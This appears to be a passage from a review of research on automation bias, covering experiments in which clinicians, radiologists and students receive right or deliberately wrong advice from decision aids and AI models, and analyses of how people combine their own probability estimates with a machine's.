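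A person may follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the gauge, look without taking in the reading, or take it in and discount it. To test whether discounting was to blame, Skitka described emergencies on paper, so that nobody could miss the conflicting evidence. In one scenario, an aircraft's computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Seventy students each decided 18 times which engine to shut down, after reading how often the computer and the gauges were right.

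The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01. Two similar studies, about a car and a nuclear reactor, gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator probably didn't check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them. This conclusion fits the attention model, although choosing between two stated percentages is much easier than reading a gauge while steering.

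The reactor study also points to a cause unrelated to machines, a preference for acting over waiting. When the computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges looked normal, students leaned towards the computer, with an average of 0.36. When the gauges indicated trouble and the computer did not, they leaned about as far towards the gauges, with an average of −0.38. In both cases, they favored the source that called for action. In the simulator, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges usually called for no action or a different one, so some of the errors of commission may come from this preference.

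Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" may mislead because it suggests that everyone who misses what an alerting system missed has trusted it too much, when different mechanisms can produce the same error. More training, a popular remedy, doesn't address all of these mechanisms. When Skitka explained both kinds of error to students before they started, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events.

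### When accepting everything is right

When a good alerting system gives no alert, that is also evidence that there is no problem. If the system flags 94% of problems and rarely raises a false alarm, the absence of an alert cuts the odds of a problem to about 6% of what they were. It is therefore sensible, at least up to a point, to look less closely when there is no alert, or to accept advice from a source that is usually right.

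Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases, a person is right in 80, and their errors are independent. The cases then divide as follows.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 76 | 19 |
| Aid wrong | 4 | 1 |

If the person accepts every prediction, 19 wrong answers become right and 4 right answers become wrong, so their score rises from 80 to 95. Each of the 4 is an error of commission and looks bad in isolation, because the person gave up a right answer. But a person who can't tell these 4 cases from the other 19 can't do better than accepting every prediction. If they kept their own answer in a random half of the disagreements, they would on average save 2 right answers but miss 9.5 corrections.

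Whether the aid's errors are independent of the person's affects only the number of errors of commission. Accepting all of the aid's answers would turn no right answers wrong if the aid failed only in cases that the person would also get wrong, and would turn 5 wrong if it failed only in cases that the person would get right. Either way, the person would end up with 95 right answers.

To do better than always following the aid, the person needs a sign that it has failed. As with judges' overrides, the sign must be strong enough, which here means more than 19/4, or 4.75, times as likely to appear when only the person is right as when only the aid is right. The gauges in the simulator easily met this threshold because they were never wrong, but a vague feeling of unease may not meet it.

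How harmful the errors are also matters. If each of the 4 errors that the aid introduces is more than 4.75 times as harmful as each of the 19 that it corrects, the person would do better to ignore it. A pilot might reasonably accept every fuel-saving route that a computer suggests but check before shutting down an engine, even if the computer is equally reliable about both.

This makes it harder to judge people who rely heavily on aids. Goddard and colleagues report that people with little experience or little confidence in their own ability rely more on aids, but inexperienced people also tend to gain the most from them. A novice who is right in 60 of 100 cases has more reason to accept an aid's answers than an expert who is right in 90.

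### What an experiment has to measure

Researchers can't distinguish automation bias from sensible deference just by counting how often people follow wrong advice. They also need to know how people would have answered without the aid, which they can find out by asking people before they see its advice or by giving a random group no aid. Otherwise they may blame the aid for errors that people would have made anyway. Beck and colleagues had no group without the aid, so their study can't show whether the suggestions made workers more or less accurate.

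The aid's reliability also matters, both in the experiment and in ordinary use. Researchers who study errors have to include plenty of them, which can make a good habit of accepting the aid's answers look bad. If the aid in the example were wrong in half of the cases instead of 5%, accepting all its answers would give 50 right answers, far fewer than the 80 the person could get alone. A participant who was used to good aids and had no warning would look badly biased.

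The AI's error rate also affects who appears to be good at checking its suggestions. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 4 of the 7 suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have been right more often than one who accepted everything. Suppose that sceptics catch an extra 10% of wrong suggestions but also reject an extra 10% of correct ones. They would gain about 1.4 right answers per 100 suggestions if 4 in 7 were wrong, but lose 9 per 100 if only 5% were wrong. The finding that sceptics made better checkers may therefore not hold for a more accurate AI.

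Finally, researchers need to know whether people had evidence against the advice and could understand it. Beck and colleagues' workers always had the source table in front of them. They caught 82% of the wrong suggestions that contained a misspelt number and about 77% of those that gave a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Many workers who accepted these last suggestions had probably looked at the table and not understood it. For one table, the suggestion was correct but confirming it took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it, whereas workers deferring to the AI would have done so.

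Skitka's simulator experiment meets these standards best. It had a group without an aid, the students knew that the aid was imperfect, and the gauges clearly and accurately showed when it was wrong. The aid raised the students' total score, but that doesn't justify their reliance on it, because they could have used it and checked the gauges too. If they had kept the 83 correct responses they made when the aid was right and handled the other 12 events correctly, they would have scored 95 instead of 88.7.

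Checking the gauges or the map before following each instruction takes attention, and it would have revealed a wrong instruction only about once in 16 checks. Skipping the checks would make sense if the students had used the time for something else, but they steered no more accurately than the students without an aid and found the task just as difficult.

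## Studies of clinicians who receive wrong advice

Most of the medical evidence on automation bias comes from experiments in which clinicians work through cases with an aid that the researchers know is sometimes wrong. Wrong advice usually lowers accuracy, by as much as about 60 percentage points, but in some experiments it has no effect. Only some of these experiments can show whether the clinicians would have done better without the aid.

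### Wrong advice about images

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers prepared a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

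| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists rejected about one in five of the system's correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying it. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the 40 test mammograms correctly and a very experienced one 28 or 29, compared with 28 for copying every suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was, an error that leads to needless tests rather than missed cancers.

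These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have rated half the images correctly, each effect would account for about 30 percentage points.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) also reports accuracy without an aid. Its results cover 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, although a trade report, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, gives the number as 572. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On two cases without AI, they were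 right 73% of the time.

They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

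| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the loss by only about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A heatmap should help a clinician notice when a model is relying on something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density, but some of the clinicians may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope reports that two-thirds of the group were unaware that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can also increase trust in AI even when its recommendation is wrong.

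Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, about four times the 2.9 points they gained from the standard model. A model that otherwise worked normally would therefore still raise their average accuracy if the bias affected fewer than about one case in five (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). But a bias about age would always affect the same people, so patients over 80 would get much worse diagnoses while younger patients got slightly better ones.

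An aid can also mislead by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, the readers made errors of omission, missing cancers they could have found on their own. The study was small, however, and the researchers deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed.

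### Trained physicians and a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would still follow a chatbot's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half saw the unaltered recommendations, while the others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

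Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the errors scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an effect of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

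The larger figure is an adjusted difference, a statistical model's estimate of the gap after allowing for other influences on the scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group somewhat stronger than the other. The adjustment widened the gap, so the physicians who saw the errors probably started with a slight advantage that hid part of the effect in the raw averages. The adjustment also widened the gap in how often the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct. Those who saw the errors were correct in 76.1% of cases and the other group in 90.5%, a raw gap of 14.4 percentage points and an adjusted gap of 18.3.

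Both figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the adjusted loss on the three with errors was twice as large, about 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

The physicians in the trial still made errors after taking the course. But all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests an additional safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

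### Wrong information or automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that Qazi's trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A physician who read the same mistakes in a textbook or heard them from a senior colleague might have done just as badly. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on technological suggestions. Comparing right suggestions with wrong ones can't show whether it mattered that they came from technology.

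To settle this, a trial would need a group that received the same wrong suggestions but believed they came from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment like this, in which physicians read incorrect advice attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the objection and fits the experiment with Greek teachers, who stayed too close to a wrong mark whether they thought it came from a colleague or an algorithm.

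Qazi's trial also had no group working without recommendations, so it can't show whether the flawed set did more harm than good. If physicians alone would have averaged 73%, the flawed set made no difference overall and the unaltered set added 12 points. If they would have averaged 85%, the unaltered set added nothing and the errors lowered the average by 12 points. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a small Japanese trial from 2021 that included an unaided group. Eleven physicians read 16 cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and another eleven read them without it. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in half the cases.

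Even a trial with both control groups could not show whether physicians had not looked for evidence themselves or had studied the case and found the wrong suggestion plausible. To distinguish the two, researchers need a record of what each physician read or looked up. The choice of remedy depends on this difference, because a warning to check the machine might help physicians who didn't look but would do little for those who looked and could not see the mistake.

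### Pathologists and a working model

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a real model's errors instead of inventing them. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the model's estimates. The researchers had trained the model on images from one dataset but also used it on images from others, so it was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

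An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with the model (about 7%), an expert whose unaided estimate had been right gave a wrong one after seeing the model's wrong estimate. Goddard and colleagues found a similar rate, 6% to 11%, in their 2012 review of clinical studies.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the model was right or the expert was wrong from the start. When the model wrongly contradicted a right answer, experts must have given up that answer more than 7% of the time. For example, if the expert had been right and the model wrong in 140 of the 560 assessments, experts would have given up the right answer in 27% of those cases.

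Some of the 38 errors might have occurred even without the model. Experts judging the same image twice do not always give the same answer, and these experts missed the true percentage by about 14 points on average when working alone, so an estimate could easily cross 25% by chance. A group that repeated the task without the model would have shown how often this happens, but all the experts used the model the second time.

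With the model, the experts' average error fell from about 14 points to 12, but its advice corrected 29 wrong answers and overturned the 38 right ones. Both happened because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the 25% cut-off, while even a small move to the wrong side of it counted as a new error. A laboratory that uses only the cut-off would therefore judge the model less favourably than one that uses the percentage itself.

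Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving the experts ten seconds for half the images. The experts changed right answers to wrong ones equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 assessments each. These wrong answers missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it. With only 19 errors in each condition, this difference is weak evidence on its own.

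There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the model when they were rushed. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far an expert's final estimate was from their original one, as a share of its combined distance from the original and from the model's estimate:

reliance = |final − original| / (|final − original| + |final − model|)

An expert who originally said 20%, saw the model's 40% and settled on 30% would have a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Experts with more experience relied on the model less.

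### Physicians who could see the outcomes

In most of these experiments, clinicians never learned whether the advice was right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would stop believing an AI if the outcomes contradicted it. The physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

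The labels were meaningless. In an experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In another, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
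|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Treating all 30 would have led to six or seven more recoveries.

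The physicians' own decisions made the labels look more accurate than they were. The average physician gave the useless drug to about 23 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 16 recovered, and to 11 patients in the other group, of whom about 8 recovered. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but anyone who counted recoveries instead of comparing rates would have thought the drug worked better for the first group. In line with this explanation, physicians who gave the drug to more patients tended to rate it as more effective, although the correlation was weak for the "highly sensitive" group.

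Physicians had some reason to keep believing the label, because with so few patients they could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points between the groups. Their high ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. The average physician treated about 35 of the 60 patients, and those patients recovered at about the same rate as the untreated ones.

The problem may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that did not emphasise that the labels came from an AI. In the experiment with the useful drug, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels. The result probably reflects a failure to learn from selective experience, which a colleague's opinion can cause as easily as an AI's label.

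Even direct feedback on the advice may not be enough to teach clinicians when to reject it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 cases each and told them after every case whether the AI's recommendation had been correct. The AI was wrong in 11 cases. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

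The clinicians could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent. They made the right choice about 66% of the time, compared with the 48% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but often accepted them anyway. Their trust fell only slightly over the session, although more than half the advice was wrong.

### Clinicians who resist

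Some clinicians are hardly affected by wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

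Each of these percentages is based on only 30 ratings, so the experiment does not prove that experts are immune. But it included readings without AI, so it is better evidence of the effect of false alarms than Dratsch's comparison between right and wrong suggestions.

The model's advice led Rosbach's pathologists to switch to the other side of the 25% line in only 67 of 560 assessments. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the suggestions were right. Such reluctance prevents some errors of commission, but it also leads clinicians to reject some good advice.

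### Why the results differ so much

The studies measure different things, so a reader can't rank them by their headline percentages.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 12 of 40 | 80% correct with right advice, 20% with wrong advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues, no heatmap | 3 of 6 predictions came from a biased model | 73% correct without AI, 62% with the biased model |
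| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Average score of 85% with no added errors, 73% with errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Set by the model's own errors | 7% of all assessments changed from right to wrong |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | 50% of wrong recommendations accepted |

Researchers who invent an aid's errors can make them as convincing as they like. A real model may make a mistake that any specialist would notice, but it may also fail on the blurred or unusual images that people find hard. Experiments with simulated aids could therefore overstate or understate how often wrong advice misleads clinicians.

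Most of the experiments also give clinicians far more wrong advice than a good aid should. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms, and inexperienced radiologists rated about 25 correctly. If only 2 suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved in the same way, the inexperienced ones would have rated about 31 correctly. They would have trailed very experienced radiologists by one or two mammograms instead of about four.

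But some aids used in real hospitals are very inaccurate. Sánchez cites an independent check of a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals, which found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

Trust built up beforehand probably matters too. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Choudhury's participants saw four correct recommendations. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether their AI had passed any tests, and think participants probably assumed it had. A hospital doctor might see hundreds of correct outputs from a good aid before its first serious error, which could make her less watchful than participants in a short experiment.

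Wrong advice is also easier to reject when checking it takes little effort. Someone reading a scan can look at the exact spot an AI has marked as an aneurysm. But checking a suggested diagnosis may require almost as much thought as making one, and checking a percentage of tumour cells means estimating it again. Sánchez suggests that this difference might explain why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested the idea directly.

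Experience helped in the studies of mammograms, aneurysms and tumour cells, although Jackson and colleagues found mixed results across the wider literature on AI support. Experience may help only when the task resembles the person's past work. The physicians in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues averaged 13 and 11 years of experience, but none had ever seen a patient with the invented disease, so they had no learned cues with which to challenge the labels.

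### Harm in practice

To estimate how often an aid turns right decisions into wrong ones, a hospital needs three numbers: how often the aid is wrong, how often its clinicians would have been right in those cases, and how often they give way to the aid when they disagree with it. In the earlier example, the aid was right in 95% of cases and the person in 80%. If clinicians with those figures gave way in 40% of disagreements, the aid would turn 1.6% of all decisions from right to wrong and correct 7.6%.

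With an aid that is wrong half the time, the same behaviour would spoil 16% of decisions and correct only 4%. The experiments mostly measure how readily clinicians defer to advice, and they do so under unusual conditions. The other numbers depend on the aid and the hospital.

A wrong decision does not always injure a patient. Another doctor may question it, a further test may contradict it, or the treatment may be the same for both diagnoses. But the consequences can also be worse than an accuracy score indicates, as when a missed cancer goes untreated for a year. In most of these studies, clinicians worked on written cases, stored images or imaginary patients, so nobody's health depended on their answers. They may have checked the advice less carefully than they would at work, or more carefully because they knew they were in a study and had fewer interruptions.

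Direct evidence from practice is only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI use may have played a part. Such claims can show that harm is possible but not how common it is, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed and patients who benefited from their doctor accepting the AI's advice.

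## Combining one's own judgement with a machine's probability

When a doctor and a decision aid give different probabilities, the doctor can combine them into a third that is more accurate than either, instead of choosing between them. To do this well, she needs to know how accurate each estimate is and how much evidence they share, and experiments suggest that people misjudge both.

### One patient, two estimates

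Suppose 10% of patients with a certain complaint have a serious disease. A doctor examines one of them and estimates the risk at 30%, while a machine's estimate is 60%. Both are well calibrated.

What she should now believe depends on what the machine used. Suppose it used only a blood sample that she has not seen, and that the blood result is independent of her examination findings among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones. She can then use Bayes' rule and multiply her own odds by the machine's likelihood ratio. The blood sample moved the odds from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. Her own odds are 3:7, and multiplying them by 13.5 gives about 5.8 to 1, or 85%.

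The combined estimate is higher than both individual estimates because the doctor and the machine each had a different reason to put the risk above 10%, and those reasons add up. Averaging the two estimates would give 45%, which is below the machine's figure even though the doctor's evidence also points towards disease.

Now suppose the machine used the blood sample and everything the doctor saw. The 60% already takes her examination into account, so the answer is 60%. Multiplying the odds would count the examination twice. This mistake, called correlation neglect, is treating the machine's estimate as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the person has already seen.

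Another common mistake is automation neglect, or giving a machine's probability less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose the doctor assumes independence but halves the weight of the machine's likelihood ratio on the logarithmic scale, which means taking its square root. This reduces the ratio from 13.5 to about 3.7, and multiplying odds of 3:7 by 3.7 gives a probability of 61%. That is 24 points too low if the evidence was independent, but nearly right if the machine had already used everything she saw, because her two mistakes almost cancel out.

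Correcting only one of the mistakes can therefore make an estimate worse. If a course taught this doctor to give the machine full weight but did not mention shared evidence, her estimate would move from 61% to 85%, when the right answer was 60%.

How much agreement between a person and a machine should count also depends on whether their evidence is independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83% chance if their evidence is independent, but still only 6.5% if the AI just repeats what the doctor noticed.

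### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study human advisers usually ask people for an estimate, show them some advice and ask again. They then calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it, and 0.5 means that they averaged it with their own estimate. In Logg and colleagues' experiment on guessing how much a man weighed, the weight given to the advice was below 0.5 whether people thought it came from an algorithm or from other people.

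Studies usually find that people give an adviser's estimate a weight below 0.5, even when the adviser is as accurate as they are. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If two people's errors are unrelated and equally large on average, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. If the errors are unrelated but the adviser's is typically half as large, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is 0.8, because the weights should be inversely proportional to the squared errors (4 to 1).

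The measure works well for estimates of a man's weight but can mislead for probabilities. In the example, a doctor who moves from 30% to the machine's 60% has given the machine a weight of 1, which looks like complete deference. But if the evidence is independent, she should have moved to 85%, a weight of about 1.8. If her first estimate had also been 60%, the formula would divide by zero, even though independent support from the machine should have raised her estimate to 95%.

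### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how experts combine their own judgement with a machine's probability. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. CheXpert, a 2019 AI model trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several abnormalities using only the image.

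For each case, the radiologists saw the X-ray, either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. They marked the probability of each abnormality on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they learned how accurate the AI was, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test.

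Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The last 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two smaller groups show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed between conditions.

To decide which assessments were right, Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to assess every patient from the X-ray and history. They counted an abnormality as present if the average of the five radiologists' probabilities was above 50%. This method measures agreement with experts, so an AI that detected an abnormality all five had missed would get a lower score for it. But many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, and the results were similar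 under several other definitions, including one that kept only the cases on which the panel gave a clear answer.

In the main results, which cover two broad types of abnormality, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and did better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not.

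Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. With them, the radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient. But seeing the patient's history cut their average error by 4%. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists who saw its estimate did better. When its probability was in the middle of the range, they did worse than with no AI. Radiologists who had been unsure also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was there did worse.

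### Two errors in one estimate

A perfect reasoner can ignore useless information, so more information should never make them worse on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to the person's own evidence. The radiologists' estimates gave 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they showed automation neglect, giving the AI far too little weight relative to their own view. They also showed correlation neglect, because the equation fitted much better when the likelihood ratio was calculated without considering what the radiologist already knew. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, but the equation reproduces the pattern of gains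 and losses.

A doctor with these weights would estimate about 48% in the 10–30–60 example, which is too low whether the right answer is 60% or 85%.

Automation neglect on its own would not explain why the AI sometimes made decisions worse. Someone who only underweights the machine's probability moves her own estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If that partial move changes her decision, the full move would have changed it too, so the new decision is better than the old one.

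Correlation neglect can make a person move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is still 10% and the doctor still says 30%, but the machine, which used everything she saw, estimates the risk at 20%. She should come down to 20%. But 20% is twice the base rate, so if she treats it as separate evidence, she goes up to 49%. With the radiologists' weights, she would go up to 37%.

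Many of the radiologists did something like this. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how someone who ignored the overlap would change their estimate, compared with a perfect reasoner. The table shows how seeing the AI's probability changed the radiologists' error in each group.

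| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25% | −9.5 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52% | +3.2 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 |

Multiplying each change by its share gives a total close to zero, which matches the lack of any average benefit.

The estimated weights describe the group, but individual radiologists varied, and about 48% did better on average with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy. That makes sense, because people need to know how good their own estimate is to weigh it properly against another.

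### The radiologist or the AI, but rarely both

If seeing the AI's estimate often does not help, a hospital might do better to choose who decides each case. For each level of the AI's probability, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether it was best to leave the decision to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and, based on the radiologists' own recommendations, treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss.

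For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If misses are costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, but in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. Compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided, the most accurate division would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

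These results come from the radiologists' mistakes in combining the estimates. If they combined them perfectly, joint decisions would become much more common once a miss cost more than $100, though the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone if a miss cost $10,000. The experiment did not test whether training could help radiologists combine the estimates better.

The calculation also considers one abnormality at a time. A real X-ray may show several, and if a radiologist has to read the image for one of them, letting the AI decide another saves little time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases that were hard for the AI. The AI was already four years old when Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in July 2023. A more accurate AI would probably take over more cases, but radiologists would not necessarily get better at combining its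 estimates with their own.

### Advice without a probability

Many aids give a recommendation without a probability, which makes it harder to decide how far to revise one's own estimate. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this with 377 American adults. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the advice is produced.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then predicted whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Either the first or the revised answer could determine whether they received a $6 bonus.

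Participants left their estimates unchanged in 78.6% of cases after seeing the AI's advice. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. The AI was right 76% of the time, so nine in ten participants would have done better by copying it.

People who were already sure moved by less than 1 percentage point on average when the AI agreed with them. The largest moves came from people who were sure and heard the AI disagree. Among those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average rose from 2.5% to 32% after the AI said "over 21". People who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer moved about 8 points.

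Bayes' rule gives almost the opposite pattern if the AI's evidence is independent of the participants' own. The AI answered "over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. That answer should raise an estimate of 45% to 69%, but an estimate of 2.5% only to 7%. By this standard, participants adjusted their estimates too little when they were unsure and too much when they were sure.

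The large moves may have been reasonable. Participants were right only 62% of the time overall, so they probably had no good reason to be 97.5% sure, and they may have realized this when the AI disagreed. The AI also used the same photograph, so its evidence was not fully independent of theirs. The small moves near 50% are harder to justify, given how much more accurate the AI was.

A simple rule fits the averages well. People keep their estimate if the recommendation agrees with the side of 50% they are already on, and otherwise move it 56% of the way to 50%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's final estimates, compared with 42% for an equation similar to the one Agarwal and colleagues used. However, when Kovach and colleagues compared the equation with a more flexible version of the rule for each participant, the equation fitted about a third of them better.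 Those people may have been weighing evidence, while the others were mostly checking whether the recommendation matched their side of 50%.

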